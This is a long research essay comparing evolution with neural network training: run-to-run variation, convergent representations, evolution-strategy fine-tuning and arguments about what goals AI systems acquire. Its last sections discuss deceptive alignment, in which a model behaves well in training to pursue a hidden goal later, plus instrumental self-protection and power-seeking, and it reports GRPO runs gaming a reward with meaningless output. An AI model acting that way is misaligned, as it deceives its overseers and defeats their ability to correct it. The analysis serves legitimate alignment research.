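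The conclusion is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers or actions and the training program rewards the better ones. The model's early attempts affect what it learns from later, so two runs can diverge through feedback, as two populations can. Developers add another source of feedback when they change the rewards or the data after seeing early results.

Shared training data can also make models from different developers alike. Many developers use much of the same public text and similar network designs, and some train their models on the output of other models. This overlap almost certainly increases agreement between models, although it is hard to say by how much. By Powell and Mariscal's standard, the models are no more independent than the sticklebacks were, so their agreement is weak evidence of what training on different data would have produced.

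### Genomes that build learners

Natural selection changes genomes, which help to build brains that then learn, whereas gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this difference undermines a comparison often used to predict a "sharp left turn", a stage at which AI systems' abilities suddenly leap ahead and methods for aligning them fail. The comparison is with humans, whose abilities grew far faster once they had culture than they could have through evolution alone.

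Pope attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that what an animal learns during its life is mostly lost when it dies. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of that learning. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generation of selection. Even if culture passes only one part in 10,000 of that learning to the next generation, it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

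Pope sees no comparable reserve in AI training. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, which retains what it learns, rather than training millions of small models from scratch, deleting them and keeping only slightly better starting conditions. Pope concludes that the human leap is no evidence that AI systems will make a similar one. He accepts that AI progress could still accelerate sharply by a different mechanism, for example if AI systems contributed to AI research.

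Some alignment researchers reply that a model's weights can also be compared to a genome, and what the model picks up from its prompt to learning within a lifetime. The prompt is often gone when the conversation ends, and much of that learning is lost with it. They also point to training from human feedback, in which a separate reward model learns what people prefer and then guides the main model, somewhat as inherited drives guide an animal's learning.

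Researchers also dispute how much of a mind comes from learning. In reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he noted that others, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give learning within a lifetime less weight. If they are right, genomes specify more of the finished mind, and the contrast between genomes and a network's weights is less sharp.

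In one model of how organisms develop, a genome really is a set of network weights. Ng and Kinjo (2022), in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, describe a model in which each gene's activity depends on the activity of the others at the previous stage:

activity of gene *i* at the next stage = σ(Σ w_ij × current activity of gene *j*)

Here w_ij is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, and σ is a function that switches the gene on or off. Ng and Kinjo point out that this network is mathematically equivalent to a recurrent neural network, which feeds its output back into itself. In this model, evolution changes the weights, but selection acts on the activity pattern the network settles into, which represents the adult organism's traits.

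The environment can influence which traits develop as well as select among them. In an experiment by the biologist Conrad Waddington, some fruit flies developed wings without the usual cross-veins, at first only after a heat shock. After about 20 generations of selective breeding, the trait had become inherited, and flies developed it without the shock.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) tested the effect of a two-level search on small neural networks. They trained each network briefly by gradient descent and selected those that performed best afterwards. The next generation inherited mutated copies of the selected networks' initial weights, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to its offspring.

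After 4,000 generations, the evolved starting weights performed no better than before on a task of matching plants and animals with their attributes, but further training took only 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without the evolution. Ordinary networks first learned to separate plants from animals and only later made finer distinctions, such as birds from fish. Networks with long-evolved starting weights no longer learned in these stages. Two starting points with equally poor loss therefore led to different courses of learning.

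Evolution searches at two levels: selection acts on an animal's overall success, and each animal learns from its own experiences. This should make what individual animals come to know less repeatable. Gradient descent corrects a model's outputs directly, so it seems fairly safe to expect trained models to agree with each other more closely than animals do on inputs like their training data. This gives little reason to expect agreement on unfamiliar inputs, where training has not corrected the outputs.

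### Is selective breeding a better comparison?

Some alignment researchers have recently proposed selective breeding as an analogy for training. Breeders decide where their animals live and which ones reproduce, much as developers choose the training data and what to reward. People bred dogs, for example, to behave well around humans rather than to leave as many descendants as possible in every environment.

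The proposal also acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because a breeder has to wait for useful variation and can select only whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch. In that respect, training is more like learning in a brain. But a breeder can choose what to select for, whereas nobody can freely choose what a human brain finds rewarding.

Selective breeding fits Lande's equation well. The equation extends an older formula that breeders use for a single trait:

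response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, and heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that offspring can predictably inherit. If a breeder chooses parents 5 centimetres longer than average and heritability is 0.4, the offspring will be about 2 centimetres longer than that average. Breeders also get changes they did not select for, such as the longer legs in the earlier example. Two breeders who start from different stock may reach the same body length with different side effects.

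If training is more like breeding than natural selection, laboratory experiments are a better guide to it than the history of life, because researchers set the conditions. But controlling what is selected for does not make every other trait repeatable. Lenski's bacterial populations evolved on glucose, and their performance differed much more from one population to another on some other nutrients than on glucose.

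### Fine-tuning language models by mutation

Developers can now compare mutation with gradient-based training in language models. An evolution strategy creates many slightly altered copies of a model, scores them and moves the original weights towards the copies that did well:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × mutation)

This is much the same calculation as the derivation at the start of the section, with scores in place of offspring. Researchers long doubted that it could work for large models. *ESSAM* (2026) describes earlier attempts that restricted the search to a small last layer or a small set of added weights.

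In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) mutated every weight in models with up to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 altered copies at each step, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two common forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates answers and a gradient update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

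One test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved, for four of the seven models.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | Best GRPO result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
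| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models, although Qiu and colleagues were testing their own method on one kind of puzzle. Both approaches follow noisy estimates of which way to move the weights, so the experiment is not a simple contest between selection and gradients. Reinforcement learning gets its variation from random choices of words, while the evolution strategy gets it from random changes to the weights.

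Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers, repeating each training run four times. The standard deviation of the final reward was 0.004 and 0.008 for the two evolution-strategy settings, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO. Some GRPO runs earned a high reward by producing short strings of meaningless symbols, but none of the evolution-strategy runs did.

On this task, mutation was therefore more repeatable than a gradient-based method, although the comparison between blind and computed steps would suggest the opposite. This is probably because GRPO estimates its gradient from randomly sampled answers, which makes the estimate noisy. Qiu and colleagues removed that source of noise from the evolution strategy by having each altered copy always choose its most likely next word. How noisy the steps are may matter more than whether the program calculates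 a gradient. But there were only four runs per setting, and models with similar rewards could still have differed in other ways.

Researchers disagree about how much evolution strategies change a model beyond the task being trained. At similar rewards, Qiu and colleagues' models stayed closer to the original model's predictions than the GRPO models, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned with evolution strategies lose many of their earlier abilities. It also finds that evolution strategies change more of the weights than GRPO, and that the total change is orders of magnitude larger.

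These findings need not conflict. Qiu and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts for the brevity task, whereas the later study tracked the models' other abilities as training continued. We would also expect random mutations to produce large changes to the weights. With 30 copies and 7 billion weights, the cosine between the combined step and the true gradient would be about √(30/7,000,000,000), or 0.00007, if the reward changed smoothly with the weights, so nearly all of each step would be perpendicular to the gradient. Much of that movement might not affect the task, but it could damage abilities that the reward does not measure.

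Evolution strategies can also train models for goals that are hard to express as an ordinary loss. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one to train models to judge whether they know an answer. The score depends on the relationship between a model's answer to a question and its separate report of whether it knows the answer. This relationship is hard to target with standard training, which works on individual examples, but an evolution strategy needs only a score for the whole model.

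Smaller networks allow a more direct comparison between mutation and selection and ordinary gradient descent. Midler and Pan Vazquez trained two networks to balance a pole on a moving platform, one by gradient descent and the other by mutation and selection. Both kept the pole upright for the maximum of 1,000 time steps in all 50 trials. The researchers then gave both networks 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of position, speed and angle, many of which a competent network would presumably never encounter in the task.

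The networks usually agreed on whether to push left or right, but the distributions of their responses differed significantly. The training method may have caused this difference. But two networks trained by gradient descent from different seeds might have differed as much, so the comparison needs several runs of each method.

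## Do repeated training runs agree in the ways that replicate populations do?

If the biology carries over, training runs that differ only in their seed should agree most on how well they perform, less on their internal mechanisms, and least on their behaviour on inputs unlike their training data. Lenski's bacterial populations roughly followed this pattern. Their fitness was nearly equal on glucose but differed much more on some other nutrients. The weakest part of the prediction is that runs should agree more on mechanisms than on behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, because differences in mechanism and behaviour have no common scale.

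### Equal scores, different answers

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same text and settings but different seeds.

On multiple-choice tests, runs of the same size reached similar accuracy. Two of the 50 runs were exceptions, both among the ten largest models. Their loss spiked during training, and their accuracy dropped. Two cases are too few to tell whether larger models are more prone to this.

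The runs agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On two science tests, kappa between runs was about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. If two models spread their answers evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%.

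Equal accuracy allows this much disagreement because two models can be right about different questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two fine-tuned models that are each 60% accurate but share only 20% of their predictions. More capable models can disagree less on the same test, since two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of the questions. Some of the disagreement between the small models probably came from guessing on questions that none of them could answer reliably.

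Runs can also agree for uninteresting reasons. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were just starting to do better than chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were giving the same wrong default answers.

They also tracked statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and spread, and used them to divide training into stages. Most runs passed through the same stages in the same order. The two outliers departed from this sequence long before their test scores fell, so runs with similar scores can already differ internally. But the method needed about 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which limits its use as an early warning.

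### Growing apart while improving

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each size to compare the models' full predictions, not just their chosen answers. For a given piece of text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) ÷ q(token)]

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two runs assign to each possible next token. Averaging over pairs of runs and over 4,662 positions in the text gives the expected divergence between seeds. The runs went through four phases:

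| Training steps | The models' predictions | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Match how common each token is, mostly ignoring context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to depend on context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | Make better use of context | Rises slowly in larger models |

The models' loss fell throughout, even while the runs were diverging. Suppose, for example, that there are two phrases, each with two candidates for the next word, and two runs that at first give every candidate a probability of 0.5. One run then learns to give the correct word in the first phrase a probability of 0.9, and the other run does the same for the second phrase. Each run's average loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40, but the divergence between them rises from 0 to 0.44. Once both runs have learned both phrases,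 their loss is 0.11 and the divergence is back to 0.

Lenski's populations also diverged genetically while all of them gained fitness. But language models have a fixed target, the text they are predicting, and any two models that matched it perfectly would have to agree. Runs of the larger Pythia models moved back towards agreement after step 2,000, whereas runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. The five runs at the largest size apparently include one of the two outliers, so the results may understate how well ordinary runs of that size agree.

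Agreement also varied between kinds of words. By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the runs ended up further apart than before training, probably because these tokens contribute little to the average loss, so training does little to correct differences in how the runs predict them.

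The last two phases also appeared in the models from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), 25 copies of the language model BERT pretrained with different seeds. BERT learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so these phases are not limited to one kind of training. Early checkpoints were not available for these models, so nobody could check for the first two phases.

### Convergent number representations

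Comparing mechanisms requires looking inside the models. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. A model stores a list of values, called an embedding, for each token it can read. Fu and colleagues put the number embeddings in order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly their values repeated at different intervals.

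Every model had peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10. A peak at 10 means that the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, have something in common. The models included GPT-2, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are transformers, the usual design for language models. They also included models of other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and older methods that only produce word embeddings.

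Fu and colleagues call this convergent evolution, but the same peaks appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. The peaks therefore don't show that a model has learned anything useful about numbers.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a simple linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models of about 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens, but altered the text for some of them. All of these models had the peaks. In the table, 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

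| Model | Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Original | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Original | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | Original | 76.7 |
| word2vec (word embeddings only) | Original | 29.3 |
| LSTM (an older design) | Original | Near 0 |
| Transformer | At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Transformer | Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
| Transformer | Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | Near 0 |

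In the LSTM, the average embedding differed from one last digit to another, which produced the peaks. But the embeddings of individual numbers varied so much around those averages that the groups overlapped. The LSTM learned to separate the groups after Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let information skip past a layer. The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered less. The transformer scored 85.4 with one optimizer and 72.1 with another.

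By Powell and Mariscal's standard, the peaks are weak evidence of convergence because all the models could have copied them from the same feature of the text. The separation of numbers by last digit is better evidence, since models of several different designs learned it and the number frequencies alone could not produce it. But those models still shared their training text and its tokenization.

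Most of these comparisons are between models of different designs, which are more like different species than replicate populations. Fu and colleagues came closer to a replicate experiment when they trained transformers only on addition, using two seeds with each of two optimizers. All the models trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits learned embeddings with the same structure. When the numbers had up to three digits, the embeddings varied with both the optimizer and the seed. With one optimizer, the model learned to solve new sums under one seed but never under the other.

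The difference came from how the models tokenize numbers. When long numbers are split into blocks of three digits, the model has to add each block separately and carry 1 if the sum exceeds 999. For example, 700 plus 600 leaves 300 in the block and carries 1 to the next, so the model has to learn to compute remainders. When every number fits in one token, the model can solve the task in several ways, and the seed influences which one it finds. Two seeds are too few to estimate how often each solution occurs, but the result fits the idea that repeated searches reach the same result more often when there are fewer good solutions.

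Networks can also end up with the same features after learning in different ways. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton, in *Same features, different encodings*, compared steady learning with "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. On three small tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, networks learned the same features either way, but some encoded them up to ten times as efficiently as others.

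### Similarity that comes from the architecture

Researchers often compare the internal activity of whole models instead of comparing individual mechanisms. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

A common measure in this research is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, the researcher makes a table of how similar its internal activity is for every pair of inputs, after subtracting the average activity. If the two tables are K and L, the score is:

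CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij ÷ √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

A CKA score of 1 means both models group the inputs the same way, apart from overall scale. Suppose each model has a single unit, and model A's unit gives 3, 2 and 1 for three inputs. If model B's unit gives 6, 4 and 2, CKA is 1. If it gives 3, 3 and 0, CKA is 0.75, because B's unit gives the same value for the first two inputs and A's does not. If it gives 3, 0 and 3, CKA is 0.

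In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. As a baseline, they compared untrained versions of 14 of the models, with random weights. The untrained models were more alike, with an average score of 0.864 against 0.612 for the trained ones. The untrained models were also more alike on a second measure, based on which problems each model places closest together (0.592 against 0.435).

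The untrained models' similarity must have come from their shared architecture and from receiving the same problems. Even with random weights, transformers pass information from layer to layer in much the same way, so they keep some of the similarities already present in the input. This similarity is closer to a body plan that two lineages inherited than to a trait that each evolved. A high CKA score between two trained transformers is therefore not, by itself, evidence that training made them converge.

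Usama and Chang go further and conclude that learning makes models diverge. The scores support this only for the kind of similarity they measure. Untrained models may be alike because they do so little to their inputs, and training may replace that similarity with a smaller amount that is learned. Subtracting one score from the other does not separate the initial similarity from the learned similarity.

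Trained models with similar activity did not reliably give similar answers. The average CKA between models was 0.875 up to the layer where a classifier could first detect whether a model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. The models' activity was also more similar on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most of them solved, except in mathematics, where the similarity score was 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but it agrees with what Fu and colleagues found for long addition.

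Another of Usama and Chang's tests is less convincing. They trained classifiers to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The classifiers were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity that the classifiers relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. They conclude that models share information about correctness but barely use it. But the classifiers had found so little shared information that removing it was unlikely to have a large effect.

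Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA can also give unrelated activity a high score when models have many units and the researcher tests them on few inputs. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the score further. Usama and Chang's groups of easy and hard problems contained only 224 and 201 problems, which may have inflated some of their scores.

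To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that the two models' activity no longer matched, then measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models place the same inputs close together. They concluded that models converge on which things are similar, but not on the overall arrangement.

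In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the second half of that conclusion. They argue that applying the correction to the best-matching pair of layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to have higher corrected scores. They regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

Shuffling does not control for shared architecture. Two untrained transformers respond to the same inputs in related ways, and shuffling breaks that match just as it breaks a learned one, so the corrected score would still include the similarity due to architecture. Researchers who want to show that training caused convergence therefore also need an untrained baseline. Shared architecture matters less when one model processes images and the other processes captions, because the raw inputs have little in common.

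### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration that equally good runs can behave differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

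On new examples similar to the training data, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both use the same words. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

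Even on the unfamiliar test, the runs performed reasonably consistently in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where the two sentences share words but the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. As with Lenski's populations on other nutrients, runs seem to agree under unfamiliar conditions when those conditions require the same abilities as the familiar ones.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the 100 models also form two groups in the space of possible weights, with those that relied on shared words in one region of low loss and those that made more use of grammar in another. This resembles a fitness landscape with two peaks of almost equal height, where chance determines which one a population climbs.

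It is unclear whether larger models are more consistent across runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT model 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Excluding the variation caused by the limited number of test questions, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model was about ten times as variable. Among the Pythia models, by contrast, larger ones agreed better. One possible reason is that fine-tuning a large model on a small set of examples sometimes fails badly. Neither comparison tested unfamiliar inputs.

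Differences between seeds do not always carry over from one set of test images to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often researchers can prove that a tiny change to an image will not change a network's answer. For networks that read handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one set of images also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For networks that look for frost in images of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. A seed's good result may therefore depend partly on the images used, and researchers need a second set to find out.

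Direct evidence on large language models is scarce. The recent Pythia studies stop at 410 million weights and mostly use familiar text or standard tests. Usama and Chang included models with up to 72 billion weights, but these came from different developers and were not replicates. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten 7-billion-weight models of the Llama-2 design from different seeds, but the checkpoints saved during training are not public. The prediction that runs agree least on unfamiliar inputs has good support from results on BERT, but applying it to current large models is mostly extrapolation.

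### Adaptation, chance and history in training

Travisano and colleagues' experiment with maltose suggests a way to test where such differences come from. A researcher could fine-tune each of several pretrained models on the same task several times, with different seeds. As with the bacteria, the average change would measure adaptation, the spread among runs from one pretrained model would measure chance, and the remaining differences between pretrained models would measure history.

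The researcher could make this comparison for task accuracy, agreement on individual answers, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and measures of internal mechanism. If training follows the biological pattern, history should matter least for task accuracy.

Researchers have already carried out much of this plan. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes language models with several pretraining seeds and several fine-tuning seeds. One question was whether they used gender as a shortcut when comparing sentences or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The analysis used an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretrained models with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same model. With *n* fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, its expected value is roughly:

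F ≈ 1 + n × (history variance ÷ chance variance)

In one test, the pretraining seed clearly affected how much the fine-tuned models relied on gender (F = 9.66). That reliance was only weakly correlated with performance on the main task (r = 0.21), so picking the model that performed best would have been a poor way to avoid reliance on gender.

A large F shows that history matters but does not measure how much. An F of 9.66 would mean that history contributed about 1.7 times as much variance as chance if there were five fine-tuning runs per model, but only 0.43 times as much if there were twenty. A fuller experiment would report the variances and the change from before to after fine-tuning.

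It would also need models whose pretraining differs in more than the seed. A researcher could pretrain models on four different collections of text, with three seeds for each, and then fine-tune each model with five seeds. These 12 pretraining runs and 60 fine-tuning runs would separate the effects of the text, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed.

The models from PolyPythias and *The MultiBERTs* could be used to run a version of this experiment without new pretraining, but only with small models that share their training text. Testing the models at several points during fine-tuning would also show whether differences from pretraining persist or fade, as the fruit flies' differences did after their breeding schedules changed.

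## What can evolutionary evidence support in arguments about the goals AI systems acquire?

The experiments with repeated training runs measured scores, predictions and internal activity, but not any goals the models may have. Alignment researchers therefore rely largely on argument to predict which goals training will produce, and some of their arguments draw on evolution.

In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) imagine alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals but know nothing of its physics. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes, from which the aliens might work out something about how water resists movement. Kulveit and Hadshar think AI researchers are in a similar position, because they have no theory of what advanced systems will be like. Researchers could look for outcomes that recur across biology, culture and technology,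 and infer pressures that would act on AI systems too. Kulveit and Hadshar accept that biology is very different from AI, but evolution has searched through ways of processing information and controlling behaviour as well as through body shapes.

Intelligence has evolved several times, including in apes, elephants, whales and dolphins, and crows, all of which are social. A possible explanation is that the hardest things for these animals to predict are other members of their group, so when some become more intelligent, it becomes more useful for the rest to do so too. If so, AI systems that train among other capable systems might face similar pressure to become more intelligent.

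The mammals on this list are weak evidence under Powell and Mariscal's test for independent origin, because they inherited the same kind of brain. Crows are stronger evidence, although they too have a vertebrate brain. Octopuses, which are not on the list, are stronger still, because their ancestors separated from ours before either lineage had a complex brain. But most octopuses live alone, so social life can't be the only way intelligence evolves.

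The evidence on agency, the pursuit of goals, is weaker. Kulveit and Hadshar call agency only "somewhat convergent", because predicting what most animals will do requires knowing their instincts, habits and limits as well as their goals. They guess that behaving more consistently takes extra information processing, which often isn't worthwhile. Yet many arguments about AI risk rely on the assumption that sufficiently intelligent systems will have coherent goals, or that almost any goal will lead a system to protect itself and seek power (instrumental convergence). Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that the conditions for some of these convergences may not hold for advanced AI. But an AI system may have far more computing power to spare than an animal's brain, so animals are not strong evidence against coherent goals either.

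Other alignment researchers treat convergence as conditional and ask what each dangerous trait depends on. One example is situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. This ability might depend on learning from data that the model's own actions produced. If so, withholding such data would be a more reliable safeguard than trying to catch every model that becomes situationally aware. Similarly, someone who wanted a world without trees would do better to prevent vascular plants from evolving than to cut down every tall plant.

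But that dependence is only a guess. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that models trained only to predict text already learn a lot about machine learning, because people write about it, although he thought the language models of the time lacked situational awareness. Developers also now train many language models with reinforcement learning, which provides the feedback that the safeguard would withhold. As with trees, the answer also depends on the definition, because behaving differently in training and in use requires less of a model than understanding itself accurately.

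### Concepts that match until someone optimises for them

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same reasoning to concepts. An exact description of an apple would need about 10^25 numbers, but the apple's position and momentum are often enough to predict where it will go. Any learner with limited memory benefits from such shortcuts. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and some notion of a solid object. They would probably have to study Earth or learn from human data to share our concepts of money or promises.

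The hypothesis is a weaker alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that concepts come from the world itself, much as a gas has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. Finding that similar learners form similar concepts would fit both hypotheses, so it can't show that very different learners would form them too.

The main example comes from image recognition. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people would, but a change that people barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers. The changes that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to be classified as a mountain had a dark outline, and the cloud's white areas became snow. According to the post,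 human-like visual concepts are convergent for learners trained on such images, but contingent on a design that enforces consistency across scales.

A model's concept of goodness might match ours in the same limited way. Suppose people value an outcome at *x* − 0.5*y*, while a model has learned to value it at *x* + 0.5*y*. In ordinary cases, *x* ranges from 0 to 10 and *y* stays within 0.1 of zero, so the two valuations never differ by more than 0.1. A powerful optimiser that could raise *y* to 100 while keeping *x* at 10 would find an outcome that the model values at 60 and people value at −40.

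The post discusses Claude Opus 3, a language model made by Anthropic, which some people believe has learned a general concept of good. If almost any capable learner would find that same concept, handing decisions to such models would be less risky. If only similar learners find it, good behaviour in ordinary cases could hide differences that further reinforcement learning would exploit. The author does not know which is true. The image experiments show that learners' concepts can match in ordinary cases and differ in others, but they don't test concepts of goodness.

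One commenter found the distinction between the two hypotheses unclear, because the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to nearly every learner. If those pressures are enough to produce "convergent" concepts, such concepts may be as widespread as "natural" ones. But the commenter doubted that different kinds of agents would all acquire the concept "good".

Another argument is that human moral instincts are adaptations to life as intelligent social primates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures could then converge on ideas of goodness that, say, an intelligent species descended from ants might lack. Language models are hard to classify here because they learn from what people write about morality but did not evolve under the pressures that shaped human instincts.

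Another objection was that moral concepts are separate from moral instincts. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism without being completely selfish or altruistic. A model could likewise learn exactly the human concept of goodness and have no motive to act on it.

One commenter suggested training one learner on another's answers, then checking whether both treat new cases the same way. This test could measure how closely the two learners' concepts agree, but not whether either learner's goals involve those concepts.

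### Two routes to a deceptive model

Hubinger argues that training is likely to produce deceptively aligned models whether path dependence is high or low. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue that goal later.

He assumes that training eventually becomes so varied and demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Such a model might share the developers' goals, aim at whatever the developers want, or deceive them. All three would behave alike in training, so the outcome depends on which kind of model training tends to find.

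For the case where path dependence is high, Hubinger supposes that a model first acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, for example, an agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level learned to go right instead. Turning such substitutes into the intended goal before the model understands its training would take many corrections, each less useful than the last. Making the model aim at whatever the developers want is also hard, because it may pick the wrong target, as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow a person.

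Hubinger thinks the deceptive route is shorter because training only has to extend the model's existing goals into the future. A model that wants to keep getting coins indefinitely, and understands that it is in training, can work out for itself that it should behave well for now. Its performance improves at once, and training then puts little pressure on its goals to change.

If path dependence is low, Hubinger expects training to favour simple solutions. A full description of what developers want is complicated, whereas a deceptive model needs only a simple long-term goal and can work out what developers want as it runs. That reasoning takes computation, so a preference for fast solutions would make deception less likely. But Hubinger expects models trained with a strong preference for speed to do worse on new data.

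In the comments, he estimated a 90% chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and a 70% chance if they kept scaling up language modelling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Another commenter, Robert Kirk, questioned both branches. He argued that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one may be difficult because the model must be able to plan that far ahead. He also argued that a deceptive model must represent what its developers want in order to comply, and that an aligned model could simply adopt that representation as its goal. If Kirk is right, a deceptive model is little or no simpler than an aligned one.

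Evolutionary experiments support the first branch's general premise that the order of steps can decide an outcome. They also give reason to distrust any ranking of routes that nobody has measured. For example, Leon and colleagues' tests showed that the first step towards growth on citrate could be helpful or harmful depending on when it happened. Researchers could run similar tests from saved copies of a partly trained model, but they would need a way to recognise deception in a model that behaves well.

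The closest evidence for the second branch is Johnston and colleagues' work on symmetric shapes, which shows that a search can keep finding simple outcomes even when selection doesn't favor them. But some simple outcomes are rare, and we can't learn from biology which goals are simple for a neural network.

Hubinger also observes that there are many more possible deceptive goals than aligned ones, since almost any long-term goal would do. But the number of deceptive goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one. If each of 1,000 deceptive goals had a probability of 1 in 10,000, together they would account for only 10% of training runs, and a single aligned goal could account for the other 90%. Hubinger's more formal version compares the simplest goal of each kind, so it depends on whether he has judged their simplicity correctly.

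Even if most training runs would produce deceptive models, those models could still be hiding different goals. The runs would then resemble each other only broadly, as replicate populations do when they reach similar fitness through different mutations.

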